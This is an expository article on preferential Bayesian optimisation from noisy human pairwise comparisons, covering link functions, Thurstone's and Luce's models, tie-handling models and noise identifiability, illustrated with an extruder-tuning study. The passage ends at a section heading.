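# Learning from noisy human pairwise comparisons in preference-based optimisation

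## Optimising an objective that only comparisons reveal

Preference-based optimisation searches for the best of many options when the only evidence is a person's answers to the question "which of these two is better?" The options may be recipes, hearing-aid settings or chatbot replies, which a person can judge but no instrument can. People answer inconsistently, and someone asked twice to compare two similar options may choose differently each time. Every algorithm in the field therefore contains some model of human error, stated or assumed.

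*Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo et al., 2025) gives an example from a food laboratory, where an operator controls the temperature, water feed rate and screw speed of an extruder, a machine that turns powdered ingredients into a fibrous meat substitute. No gauge measures the product's overall quality, which depends on fibrousness, gumminess and other properties, so a person has to assess it while it is still warm. A change of settings needs five to ten minutes to take effect, and the assessment takes about as long. Testing every combination of ten values per setting would require a thousand products and, at five minutes each, more than eighty hours of production, whereas the operators in the study had only 30 rounds.

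Similar problems arise wherever users judge quality by how something looks or feels. *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning* (Rvzhov, 2026) lists prosthetics, exoskeletons, smoke animations, robot controllers and the surface finish of 3D-printed parts.

### Why ask for comparisons

The operator could instead score each product from 0 to 100. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) gives the usual argument against this: people use different scales, their scales drift during a session, and early examples anchor them. An operator who gives a mediocre first product 80 has little room left to score better ones. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) makes the same point about engineers who tune controllers, but as an expectation rather than a measured result.

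*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with 100 people in each. Some participants gave numbers, and the others said which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then turned the numerical answers into comparisons by ordering them, and counted mistakes. Direct comparison produced fewer mistakes and took less time in all seven tasks. The error rate was 6% for direct comparisons and 18% for numerical answers when people judged the areas of circles, and 17% and 46% when they judged distances between cities. For advertising taglines, where "error" could only mean disagreement between answers, the rates were 29% and 31%. Evidently people do not compare items by scoring each one first. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that comparing paintings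 was about 60% faster than rating them, but the study had only five raters, and comparison improved accuracy for some and worsened it for others.

However, a comparison yields at most one bit of information, and Shah and colleagues show that, for the same number of answers, comparisons give the better estimate only if their noise is low enough. Pairs are also not clearly the best format. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) had 360 people adjust text summaries or photo colours using six different interfaces. People went through fewer rounds with pairs than with single ratings, but in the text task they were not significantly more satisfied. The paper recommends letting people rank several options and show the distances between them, but its regressions support this over plain ranking only for photos, not for text.

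Whitfill and Slocum (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, which is that comparisons discard the strength of a preference. Correcting a dangerous medical error and tidying a sentence each count as one win. They prove that no procedure that uses only comparisons can always find the best language model, because choosing a model requires weighing gains on some prompts against losses on others. The extruder operator does not face this trade-off. The operator judges one product at a time, as a whole, so finding the best settings requires only the order of the products.

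### Latent utility and the link function

Nearly all methods assume that each option x has a latent utility f(x), an unobserved number that measures how good the option is to the person judging. If the person never erred, their answers would reveal only the order of the utilities. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) points out that any increasing transformation of f represents the same preferences.

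Errors change this, because their frequency depends on the utility gap, the difference in latent utility between the two options. A link function is the curve that turns a utility gap into the probability that the better option wins. The probit link follows from a simple story about perception. The person perceives f(x) plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise scale. Each option gets its own independent error, so the error in the perceived gap has variance 2σ², and

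P(x beats x′) = Φ((f(x) − f(x′)) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Psychologists know this as the Thurstone–Mosteller model; its roots go back to 1927. The main alternative is the logistic link of the Bradley–Terry model:

P(x beats x′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (f(x) − f(x′)))).

Here β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to choose either option, and as β grows they choose the better one almost every time.

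The probit and logistic curves hardly differ in the middle of their range. With σ = 1 and β = 1.13, both have the same slope at a gap of zero, and at a gap of 1 the better option wins about 76% of the time under either link. At a gap of 5, the expected rate of wrong answers is about one in 4,900 under the probit link and one in 280 under the logistic link. A single careless answer to an easy question therefore distorts a probit fit more than a logistic one.

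Some papers, including *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (Wu and Gardner, 2026), use σ for the noise in the gap itself and drop the √2, so values of σ need converting before comparison. Wu and Gardner also note that the scale of f can absorb σ, since doubling both f and σ leaves every probability unchanged. Both formulas describe a forced choice. Erarslan and colleagues also let their operators answer "the same", which brings in the just-noticeable difference, the smallest difference a person detects reliably.

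### One round of preferential Bayesian optimisation

Preferential Bayesian optimisation keeps a probability distribution over f and uses it to choose each comparison. Before the first answer, this distribution is usually a Gaussian process.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. It is specified by a mean function, often zero everywhere, and a kernel, which gives the covariance between the values at any two points. A common kernel makes the correlation fall with distance d as exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is a lengthscale. With a lengthscale of 10 °C, the correlation is 0.88 between the utilities of products made 5 °C apart and 0.01 for products made 30 °C apart. The kernel expresses the assumption that similar settings give similar products, which lets a few answers inform predictions about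 untried settings.

Suppose, for illustration, that only the extruder's temperature varies, that f has prior mean 0 and variance 1 at every temperature, that the lengthscale is 10 °C, and that σ = 0.5. The operator compares products made at 130 °C and 150 °C and prefers the one made at 150 °C. Bayes' rule reweights every possible utility curve by its likelihood, the probability that the link function assigns to this answer. Curves that are much higher at 150 °C than at 130 °C gain weight, and curves that are much lower at 150 °C lose most of theirs.

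The reweighted distribution, the posterior, is no longer Gaussian. A measured value with normal error would have kept it so, but a yes-or-no answer skews it. Most methods therefore replace it with a Gaussian approximation. Laplace's method fits one at the peak of the posterior; Erarslan and colleagues use variational inference, which searches for a Gaussian close to the posterior. For a single answer Rvzhov gives a closed formula that matches the exact mean and covariance:

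new mean at x = old mean at x + (κ(x)/r) · φ(η/r)/Φ(η/r).

In this formula, η is the expected gap, winner minus loser, before the answer; κ(x) is the covariance between f(x) and the gap; r² is the variance of the gap plus the noise variance 2σ²; and φ is the normal density. In the example, the expected utility rises from 0 to 0.46 at 150 °C and falls to −0.46 at 130 °C. At 155 °C, where the machine has made nothing, it rises to 0.45. At 180 °C it moves by less than 0.01. Much uncertainty remains after one answer. The standard deviation at 150 °C shrinks only from 1 to 0.89, and if the operator judged the same pair again, the predicted probability of 150 °C winning would be 78%.

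The acquisition rule then picks the next comparison by scoring possible questions on how much their answers should help the search. It has to balance settings that already look good against settings about which little is known. In the extruder study, each new product was compared with the previous one, since older ones had gone cold, so the rule only had to choose new settings. The machine makes the product, the operator answers, and the update runs again. Ryzhov's scheme treats each approximate posterior as if it were an exact prior for the next answer. This is fast, but the errors can build up, and his comparison policy is designed to limit them. Other methods refit all the answers every time, which takes more computation as answers accumulate.

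When the budget runs out, the method recommends the settings with the highest posterior mean. Three operators used this procedure on the real extruder. The first 15 of their 30 rounds followed a preset design. All three found the final product satisfactory. Each then tried one to four times to beat it by hand, and none preferred the result. There was no control group, so this shows that the procedure is workable but not that it found the best settings.

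### Dueling bandits and reward models

The same problem is also studied in the theory of bandits, named after slot machines, where a learner repeatedly picks an "arm" and sees a reward. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two arms and sees only which one won. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the setting to work by Yue and Joachims in 2009. Much of the research deals with a small number of arms, where the learner estimates a table of win probabilities through sorting or tournaments. This is impractical when there are as many arms as an extruder has settings, so later versions assume, as preferential Bayesian optimisation does, that similar arms have similar latent utilities. Bandit research differs in that it scores the learner on every duel, because in applications such as recommendations or web search, a real user has to put up with whatever the learner tries.

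The largest application by volume of data is training language models. Annotators choose between two responses to a prompt. Developers fit a neural network, the reward model, to these choices through the logistic link, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model takes the place of f. A Gaussian process would be a poor substitute for the neural network because its standard computations grow with the cube of the number of data points. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) identifies the growth in computation with both data and dimensions as the obstacle.

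### Three kinds of regret

Regret is the utility lost relative to the best option. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) gives two standard ways to measure it for a comparison. Average regret is the shortfall of the pair's mean utility, and weak regret is the shortfall of its better member. Suppose the best possible extruder settings have utility 10, and the operator judges four products in succession, each against the one before, with utilities 4, 6, 9 and 7. The comparison between the second and third products has an average regret of 2.5 and a weak regret of 1.

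| Comparison | Utilities | Average regret | Weak regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 and 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Second | 6 and 9 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Third | 9 and 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Cumulative | | 9.5 | 6 |

Cumulative regret is the sum of the regret over all comparisons. It suits cases where the person experiences every trial, such as with office temperature or search results. Simple regret is the gap in utility between the optimum and the best option tried so far, which here is 10 − 9 = 1. Inference regret is the same gap for the final recommendation. If the model recommends untried settings with utility 9.5, inference regret is 0.5. If a few wrong answers lead it to recommend the last product, inference regret is 3, even though simple regret is still 1.

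For the extruder, inference regret is the measure that matters, since the laboratory will run the recommended settings and throw the trial products away. Simple regret is awkward in this field because, as Erarslan and colleagues point out, identifying the best of the tried products requires the true utilities. All these measures require the true f, so researchers compute them on artificial test functions, but an optimiser can at least make a recommendation without it. The measures are also connected. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, proved the first bound on cumulative regret for preferential Bayesian optimisation and derived from it a way to report a solution with a guaranteed rate of convergence.

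### Where the noise model enters

The noise model first matters when fitting f, because it determines how much weight each answer gets. In the temperature example, the same answer from the operator raises expected utility at 150 °C by 0.46 when σ is 0.5, but by only 0.22 when σ is 2. An optimiser that assumes too little noise will treat a careless mistake as strong evidence.

The noise level also affects which pairs are worth comparing. If two options are nearly tied, the answer is close to a coin toss, and if one is far better, the answer is predictable, so neither comparison provides much information. The useful pairs are those whose gap, relative to the noise, lies between these extremes.

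Regret bounds usually assume that a particular link function is true, and its shape affects the bound. Under the logistic link with β = 1 and utilities between −5 and 5, the worse option of the most unequal pair wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. Many earlier bounds multiply the regret by a constant of about 22,000 in this case, whereas Ben Yahmed and colleagues confine the constant to a lower-order term. Most methods also assume that σ is the same for every option. *Anchor-Based Heteroscedastic Noise for Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Sinaga, Martinelli and Kaski, 2024) gives the example of a chemist who compares familiar molecules with confidence and unfamiliar ones with hesitation. A model with constant σ is then misspecified because its noise does not match the way the chemist answers, and a theorem that assumes constant noise does not apply to the chemist's answers.

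## How perceptual noise and thresholds shape a pairwise judgement

In the 1830s the German physician Ernst Weber found, in early experiments with weights, that the smallest increase a person notices is roughly a fixed fraction of the starting weight. Someone who can only just tell 105 g from 100 g will need an increase of about 10 g to notice a change from 200 g. The rule holds fairly well for moderate stimuli in many senses but is inaccurate for very faint ones.

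Gustav Fechner used this in 1860 to construct a scale of sensation. He assumed that every JND feels equally large. A step from 100 g to 105 g then adds as much felt heaviness as a step from 200 g to 210 g, so sensation grows with the logarithm of the weight. Fechner never measured how heavy the weights felt, so his logarithmic law depends on that assumption.

Over repeated trials, the share of correct answers rises gradually from 50% towards 100% as the difference between two stimuli grows. The JND is the difference at which this share reaches a level the experimenter has chosen, so a JND is hard to interpret without that criterion. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) gives 75% as a typical criterion for telling two stimuli apart and 84% for detecting a faint one. Under the probit link with σ = 0.04, a person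 reaches 75% at a utility gap of 0.038 and 84% at a gap of 0.056.

### Two noisy impressions

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), traced the slope to inconsistency in the judge. Someone who looks at the same handwriting specimen on several occasions finds it a little better on some and a little worse on others. Thurstone described each specimen by the centre of these impressions, S, which corresponds to latent utility, and by their standard deviation, σ. When the person compares two specimens, both errors enter the perceived gap, so its variance is

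σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂,

where r is the correlation between the two errors. The law of comparative judgement follows:

S₁ − S₂ = z √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

Here z is the point where the cumulative standard normal distribution equals the observed share of votes for specimen 1, so a share of 75% gives a z of 0.67. If the errors are independent and have the same variance σ², the variance of their difference is 2σ² and the law becomes the probit link. In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, Thurstone warned against confusing σ, which measures the error for a single stimulus, with ordinary observational error, which combines the errors for two.

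Thurstone set out five cases of the law of comparative judgement, from the general formula to a version that assumes independent errors of equal variance. Most preferential Bayesian optimisation uses this last version, which Thurstone recommended only for "rather coarse scaling".

Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with unequal errors. Specimens A, B and C have average excellence 0, 2 and 5, with standard deviations of 2, 3 and 4.5. People prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, although the gap between B and C is one and a half times as large. A model with constant σ would treat the two gaps as equal. The example also contradicts Fechner's assumption that differences people notice equally often are the same size. Thurstone concluded in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that Weber's and Fechner's laws are separate claims, and that data can confirm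 one without the other unless all the stimuli are equally noisy.

The errors in judging two specimens can be correlated. A judge in a generous mood overrates both, and the shared part of the error cancels when they are compared. With a correlation of r = 0.5, the variance of the gap falls from 2σ² to σ². Contrast has the opposite effect, because an unusually fine specimen makes the one beside it look worse. Thurstone conjectured that contrast would be strong for weights and shades of grey but slight for complicated things such as handwriting, so he set r to zero for the latter. He left the conjecture for experiments to test.

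Thurstone defined the scale as the spacing of specimens that makes impressions normally distributed, so he did not claim normality as an empirical finding. The definition still has a testable consequence, because the spacing that makes impressions of one specimen normal must also do so for the other specimens it is confused with.

### Indifference below a threshold

Thurstone's law applies to experiments that forbid the answer "equal". It assumes that any perceived difference, however tiny, decides the answer, and he conceded that this was probably not quite right for the smallest ones. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, built a theory on the exception. If people cannot discriminate utility perfectly, they may have no preference at all between options that are close enough. In the notation used here, a person prefers x to x′ only if

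f(x) > f(x′) + γ,

and is otherwise indifferent. Mathematicians call an ordering of this kind a semiorder.

His example is a row of 401 cups of coffee, offered to someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. The first cup contains one cube's weight of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five. Nobody can taste a difference of a hundredth of a cube, so the person is indifferent between every cup and its neighbour. If indifference were transitive, the person would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, which contradicts their preference for one cube over five.

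Indifference need not be transitive. If three options have utilities 0, 0.03 and 0.06 and the threshold γ is 0.04, the person is indifferent between the first and second and between the second and third, but prefers the third to the first. Strict preference remains transitive, because two gaps that each exceed γ add up to more than 2γ. An optimiser that recorded each "the same" answer as an exact equality could chain these answers together and treat the best and worst options as equally good.

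A threshold also gives utility a unit, which error-free preferences lack. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* points out that the utility function is almost unique when just-noticeable differences (JNDs) are positive. It describes the standard economic model, in which indifference is transitive, as an idealisation that sets the JND to zero.

Under Luce's threshold rule, a person who compares the same two options again gives the same answer every time, whereas under Thurstone's law, which models noise, the answers vary. They vary most when the options are close. Luce's rule therefore cannot account for the inconsistent answers real people give. Benavoli and Azzimonti turn it into a Gaussian process model by discarding every utility curve that violates any recorded answer, so if someone prefers 20 °C to 18 °C and later reverses that preference, no curve remains.

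Their tutorial also considers a person choosing between options they cannot tell apart. It models these answers with the probit link, using σ in place of the threshold. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023) likewise uses a single probit formula for both limited discernibility and noise. This is convenient for prediction, but the formula can no longer be used to distinguish a person who perceived the wrong difference from one who perceived no difference and guessed.

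### The three-outcome model

Erarslan and colleagues combine the two accounts. Their operator perceives a noisy gap, as in Thurstone's law, and then applies a threshold to it, as in Luce's. If the perceived gap exceeds γ, the answer is "better". If it is below −γ, the answer is "worse". Anything between is "the same". For a true gap Δ the probabilities are

P(better) = Φ((Δ − γ) / (√2 σ)),

P(worse) = Φ((−Δ − γ) / (√2 σ)),

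P(the same) = 1 − P(better) − P(worse).

The model reduces to the probit link when γ = 0 and approaches Luce's rule as σ approaches zero. When σ and γ are both 0.04, the noise in the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.057, and the answers are as follows.

| True gap | "Better" | "The same" | "Worse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| 0.04 | 50% | 42% | 8% |
| 0.08 | 76% | 22% | 2% |
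| 0.12 | 92% | 8% | 0.2% |

Because perception is noisy, answers change gradually as the gap between two options passes the threshold γ. This person calls two equally good options "the same" only about half the time, and says "better" half the time when the gap is exactly γ. A single "the same" is therefore weak evidence of equality. It is 1.2 times as likely when the gap is 0 as when it is 0.04, and 2.3 times as likely as when the gap is 0.08. The threshold γ also differs from the JND a laboratory would report. This person reaches 75% correct in forced choice at a gap of 0.038, but says "better" 75% of the time only at a gap of 0.078.

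Erarslan and colleagues chose γ = 0.04 for their simulations partly to resemble the extruder operators, each of whom answered "the same" two to four times. With this value, between 10% and 35% of random pairs are judged "the same" on their seven artificial test functions, depending on the function. The scale of f is arbitrary, so the threshold is meaningful only relative to σ. With σ fixed at 0.04, the fitted thresholds for the three operators were 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05, which imply that they would answer "the same" to a true tie 28%, 52% and 62% of the time. Each operator gave so few such answers that the differences between operators may well be due to chance.

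### What forced choice hides

Fechner let people say that they could not decide, and counted each such answer as half right and half wrong. According to García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, the undecided answer fell out of use when signal detection theory arrived, which treats every perceived difference as enough for a decision. Experimenters still kept telling people to guess when unsure.

How people guess when they are undecided affects the data. In the example above, with a true gap of 0.04, a person who follows whatever slight difference they perceive when undecided chooses the better option 76% of the time, compared with 71% for a person who tosses a coin. Guesses can also favour one position. A person who picks "first" in 80% of undecided cases will choose the first of two identical products 66% of the time, and an analyst who fits a plain probit link to those answers will find a false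 utility gap of 0.023.

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana reanalysed an experiment on line length that shows how serious the ambiguity can be. Two people compared vertical lines of various lengths with a horizontal line of 104 pixels, 100 times for each length and each arrangement on the screen. They did this once with three possible answers and once under forced choice. Perceived length is known to depend on a line's orientation, so a model that ignores orientation should fit badly. Such a model did fit the three-outcome answers very badly, but it fitted the forced choices about as well as the correct model did, provided that it allowed for biased guessing. It was therefore impossible to tell from the forced choices whether orientation had affected the perceived lengths or the two people had only guessed in a biased way.

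The same paper tested this in 2,000 runs, each with a simulated judge whose noise and thresholds were known and who answered 880 questions. Estimates were most accurate from three-outcome answers, less accurate from "same" or "different" answers, and least accurate from forced choices, where the threshold estimates were very poor. Similarly, for judgements about which of two events seems to come first, *Independent-channels models of temporal-order judgment revisited* reports that tasks with more than two possible answers distinguish better between theories of how people decide.

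This is a good argument for offering "the same" as an answer, though the experiments had far more data than an optimiser gets. The simulations deliberately assumed plenty of trials at informative levels, whereas an extruder operator answers about 30 questions and rarely sees the same pair twice. Estimating γ and σ is harder with so little data, but response times may help.

### Lapses, order and drift

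The three-outcome model assumes that people report what they perceive, but they sometimes press the wrong key or stop paying attention, so García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana add a small probability of misreporting to their model. Misreporting matters most for easy questions. In the running example, a person comparing options with a gap of 0.2 should answer "worse" about once in 90,000 comparisons. If they misreport 2% of their judgements, and half of those misreports come out as "worse", the rate is one in 100. Almost every wrong answer to an easy question is then a misreport, and increasing σ to explain these answers would make the person look much less reliable on close comparisons than they are.

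Presentation order can also bias judgements. In one of the reanalysed experiments, three people made between 884 and 915 judgements each about which of two successive displays contained a faint striped patch. The order of presentation shifted one person's answers in one direction, shifted another's in the opposite direction and had no effect on the third's, so no standard correction could have suited all three. The paper's model represents such a bias by thresholds that are not symmetric about zero. For example, suppose a person answers "second" when the second option seems better by at least 0.02, but "first" only when the first seems better by at least 0.06. With σ = 0.04, that person will answer "second" 36% of the time and "first" 14% of the time when comparing two identical products.

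Researchers in a laboratory can present each pair in both orders and compare the results. This is impossible with the extruder because the new product always comes after the old one. A bias towards the second product therefore looks the same as a preference for the new settings in any single comparison. Erarslan and colleagues note that their model leaves out order effects and carry-over, in which one product changes how the next one seems. Carry-over is plausible in their setting because each product serves as the reference for the next.

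Reliability can also change during a session. For *A Differentiable Perceptual Audio Metric Learned from Just Noticeable Differences* (2020), researchers asked people whether two recordings were the same or different, and chose each new recording to lie near the listener's estimated JND. Their procedure allowed for noisier answers at the start, while listeners were getting used to the task. It also chose questions that should have ended any run of identical answers, and discarded listeners whose runs continued, on the grounds that they were not paying attention. An optimiser that serves one person cannot discard that person. Fatigue would make late answers less reliable. A constant σ cannot represent either change in reliability, and gives the first and last answers of a session the same weight.

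### Options that differ in several ways

A person may hesitate between two laptops because one is faster and the other lighter. Benavoli and colleagues call such options incomparable and represent them with several utilities instead of one. Suppose three laptops score (1, 0), (0.54, −0.84) and (0, 1) on two qualities. The first beats the second on both, so the person can reject the second. Neither the first nor the third beats the other on both, so these two are incomparable.

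If two laptops are equally good, a clearly noticeable gain in speed for one should settle the choice, but if they are incomparable, the faster laptop can become faster still, (1.2, 0) against (0, 1), without settling it. The three-outcome model has only one utility, so an answer of "the same" is treated as a sign that the two options are about equally good. Erarslan and colleagues report that operators, especially inexperienced ones, often cannot choose between products that are poor in different ways. A threshold on a single utility probably does not describe this hesitation, even if it does better than forcing an answer.

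Even when a person prefers one product, the comparison can also be harder if the products differ in kind. Suppose products A and B come from the same recipe, A is better by 0.03, and C is a quite different product exactly as good as B. Because A and B are so alike, the errors in judging them are strongly correlated, say r = 0.9. If each error has standard deviation σ = 0.04, the person prefers A to B 95% of the time and B to C half the time. The errors for A and C are independent, so the person prefers A to C only 70% of the time, although the gap is again 0.03.

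No link function that depends on the utility gap alone can produce this pattern. Any such function satisfies strong transitivity: if A wins at least half its comparisons with B, and B wins at least half its comparisons with C, then A's win rate against C must be at least the larger of those two rates, here 95%. Moderate transitivity requires only that it be at least the smaller, here 50%. In *Moderate Utility*, He and Natenzon (2023) describe a robust class of observed choices that violate the strong condition but satisfy the moderate one. Their model accounts for these choices by including how much the options differ from each other as well as how good they are. Thurstone's general formula could do the same with a separate r for every pair, but he saw that this would leave more unknowns than observations, so he assumed a constant r.

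### From weights to preferences

Thurstone's law applies most directly to one person who judges each pair of stimuli several hundred times, which is practical for comparing weights but hardly for comparing meat substitutes. Thurstone also proposed asking a group of people to judge each pair once and treating their answers as if they came from a single noisy judge. He thought this was safe if the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudice. Disagreement between people then counts as noise, so a large σ may mean that everyone is unsure or that people are sure but disagree with each other.

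Thurstone also applied the law beyond physical stimuli. *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* calls its study of which nationalities people prefer "a rather severe test" of the law, which was usually applied to lifted weights, grey papers and line lengths. The form of the law can therefore be tested on preferences, but the size of a JND cannot be carried over from physical stimuli, because a physical JND is measured in units such as grams or degrees, while a preference depends on utility.

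How a physical JND relates to the utility threshold γ depends on the slope of f. Suppose the utility of the extruder's product is f(t) = 1 − ((t − 150)/100)², where t is the temperature in °C, and suppose γ = 0.04. Products made at 190 °C and 195 °C differ in utility by 0.0425, just above the threshold. Products made at 150 °C and 170 °C differ by 0.04, which only just reaches the threshold even though the temperature difference is four times as large, because f is flat near its optimum at 150 °C. The operator may easily feel that the product made at 170 °C is firmer and still have no preference. A physical JND does set a lower limit, since a person who cannot tell two products apart by any sense has no basis for preferring one. Erarslan and colleagues argue from such limits that a threshold of exactly zero is unrealistic for human judges, but the limits of the senses do not determine γ.

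## Fitting the noise and the threshold together with the objective

An optimiser that relies on human answers has to estimate the utility function f, the noise scale σ and, if the person may answer "the same", the indifference threshold γ, all from the same few dozen answers. Some facts about f, σ and γ cannot be learned however many questions the person answers, and others can be learned only if "the same" is an allowed answer.

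### Only ratios show in the answers

In the three-outcome model, the chance of each answer depends only on (Δ − γ)/(√2 σ) and (−Δ − γ)/(√2 σ), where Δ is the true utility gap. If f, σ and γ all grow by a factor c, the gap grows by the same factor and c cancels:

(cΔ − cγ) / (√2 cσ) = (Δ − γ) / (√2 σ).

A person with σ = γ = 0.04 answers "better" 76% of the time when the gap is 0.08, and a person with σ = γ = 1 does so when the gap is 2. No set of comparisons can distinguish these two people, so we can learn only the ratios f/σ and γ/σ from the answers. Adding a constant to f also leaves the answer probabilities unchanged, because the formulas use only gaps in f.

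The modeller therefore has to fix one scale by convention. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana set the standard deviation of the noise to 1. Benavoli and Azzimonti divide utility by σ in their probit model and by γ in their noise-free threshold model. Erarslan and colleagues set σ to 0.04. The choice is as harmless as a choice of units, provided that everything else is free to adjust.

Once one scale is fixed, the prior variance of f can be interpreted. With σ = 1, a prior variance of 4 implies that utilities typically vary by about twice as much as the noise. Benavoli and Azzimonti point out in their tutorial that the answers identify this variance in the probit model, because it governs how often the person errs. If the person never errs and has no threshold, the answers do not identify the variance, and they set it to 1. With a threshold but no noise, they call the variance weakly identifiable,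 because answers of "the same" give some idea of how large the gaps in utility are relative to γ.

### Why forced choice hides the threshold

Suppose someone with σ = γ = 0.04 has to pick one of two options, and guesses at random when the perceived gap is between −γ and γ. Their chance of picking the better option is P(better) plus half of P(the same). The table compares this person with someone who has no threshold but slightly noisier perception.

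| True gap | Correct with σ = 0.04, γ = 0.04 | Correct with σ = 0.05, γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 60.9% | 61.1% |
| 0.04 | 71.1% | 71.4% |
| 0.08 | 87.2% | 87.1% |
| 0.12 | 96.0% | 95.5% |

The two people differ by less than half a percentage point at every possible gap. An experimenter would need about 17,000 answers at a gap known to be exactly 0.12 to tell 96.0% from 95.5% with the usual 5% significance and 80% power. An extruder operator gives about 30 answers, at unknown gaps.

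If the person follows whatever slight difference they perceive instead of guessing, the threshold has no effect on forced choices, so it cannot be estimated from them, however many are collected.

Real forced-choice data are consistent with this. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* fitted two models to 19 sets of answers in which participants showed a significant bias towards one response. One model had a single cut-off between the two responses, and the other had a band of uncertainty within which participants guessed. By the Akaike information criterion, which weighs goodness of fit against the number of parameters, the single cut-off was better in 18 of the 19 sets, and in all 19 when the band had to be symmetric. This is weak evidence that people have no band, because the model with a band would also do worse if the band's effect on choices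 resembled extra noise. But it suggests that adding a threshold to a forced-choice model gains little. A plain probit predicts the choices just as well, though its σ may include more than perceptual noise.

### What a third answer adds

A person with σ = 0.05 and no threshold (γ = 0) never answers "the same", whereas a person with σ = γ = 0.04 gives that answer for 52% of true ties. A single answer of "the same" therefore rules out γ = 0, unless it was a slip.

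With enough repetitions, one pair of options is sufficient to determine both ratios. Let z_b and z_w be the points at which the cumulative normal distribution equals the observed shares of "better" and "worse". Then

γ/σ = −(z_b + z_w)/√2 and Δ/σ = (z_b − z_w)/√2.

If the person answers "better" 50% of the time, "the same" 42% and "worse" 8%, z_b is 0 and z_w is about −1.41. Both ratios are then 1, which matches a gap of 0.04 for a person with σ = γ = 0.04. Forced choice would give only one number for the same pair, the 71% of correct choices, which is not enough to calculate two unknowns.

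Discarding the undecided answers would bring back the problem in another form. When this person states a preference, they are right 86% of the time at a utility gap of 0.04 and 98% of the time at a gap of 0.08. A plain probit fitted to those answers would give a σ of 0.026 to 0.028 instead of 0.04. If σ were fixed at 0.04, the fit would instead overestimate the utility gaps by a factor of about 1.5.

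### Four ways to model "the same"

The threshold probit, the basis of the three-outcome model, goes back to work by the statisticians Glenn and David in 1960. Rao and Kupper proposed the logistic equivalent in 1967. It shifts the Bradley–Terry curve by the threshold:

P(better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Δ − γ))),

P(worse) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(−Δ − γ))),

and the remaining probability goes to "the same". Davidson's model of 1970 has no band. It gives "the same" a weight of its own, ν, which competes with the weights of the two options:

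P(better) = exp(βΔ/2) / (exp(βΔ/2) + exp(−βΔ/2) + ν),

P(the same) = ν / (exp(βΔ/2) + exp(−βΔ/2) + ν).

The fourth model is the hard band that Benavoli and Azzimonti take from Luce, in which the person answers "the same" exactly when the true gap is at most γ. The table shows how often each model predicts "the same". The hard band has γ = 0.04, and the other three models have parameters that give 52% "the same" at a true tie and 50% "better" at a gap of 0.04.

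| True gap | Threshold probit | Rao–Kupper | Davidson | Hard band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 52% | 52% | 100% |
| 0.04 | 42% | 41% | 42% | 100% |
| 0.08 | 22% | 21% | 24% | 0% |
| 0.12 | 8% | 8% | 11% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 0% |

Thirty answers were too few to tell the three smooth models apart. The models differ mainly for options that are far apart, where "the same" is about eight times as likely under Davidson's model as under the threshold probit. This matters if an operator sometimes answers "the same" because two products are poor in different ways, since such answers distort a probit fit most and a Davidson fit least.

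*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties (2024)* points out that Davidson's model satisfies Luce's choice axiom and Rao and Kupper's does not. Under the axiom, the odds of "better" against "worse" depend only on the relative strengths of the two options, here exp(βΔ). Under Davidson's model, the answers that state a preference therefore follow an ordinary Bradley–Terry curve, and discarding the ties loses information but does not distort f. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, use a similar two-stage structure for a language model that compares texts. The language model mentions a feature with a probability that grows with the difference between the texts, and if it mentions the feature, it names a winner. An unmentioned feature is evidence that the two texts are alike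 in that respect.

Davidson's ν measures how common ties are, not a distance on the utility scale. This is not a drawback when ranking competitors, and *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots (2024)* considers both logistic models for chatbot comparisons, where ties are frequent. A model with a threshold in units of utility is better for an optimiser that has to identify which settings a person could not tell apart.

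The hard band is the least realistic of the four, but the tutorial's example shows how much can be inferred from a few "no noticeable difference" answers when there is no noise. A simulated person who cannot discern utility gaps of up to 0.025 compares 19 pairs of room temperatures between 10 °C and 25 °C, giving 17 preferences and two "no noticeable difference" answers. The fitted model predicts with high probability that the person prefers 20 °C to 18 °C, a pair not in the data, but leaves open whether they can tell 13 °C from 18 °C. With 40 pairs, it predicts that they probably cannot.

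### From a preset threshold to a learned one

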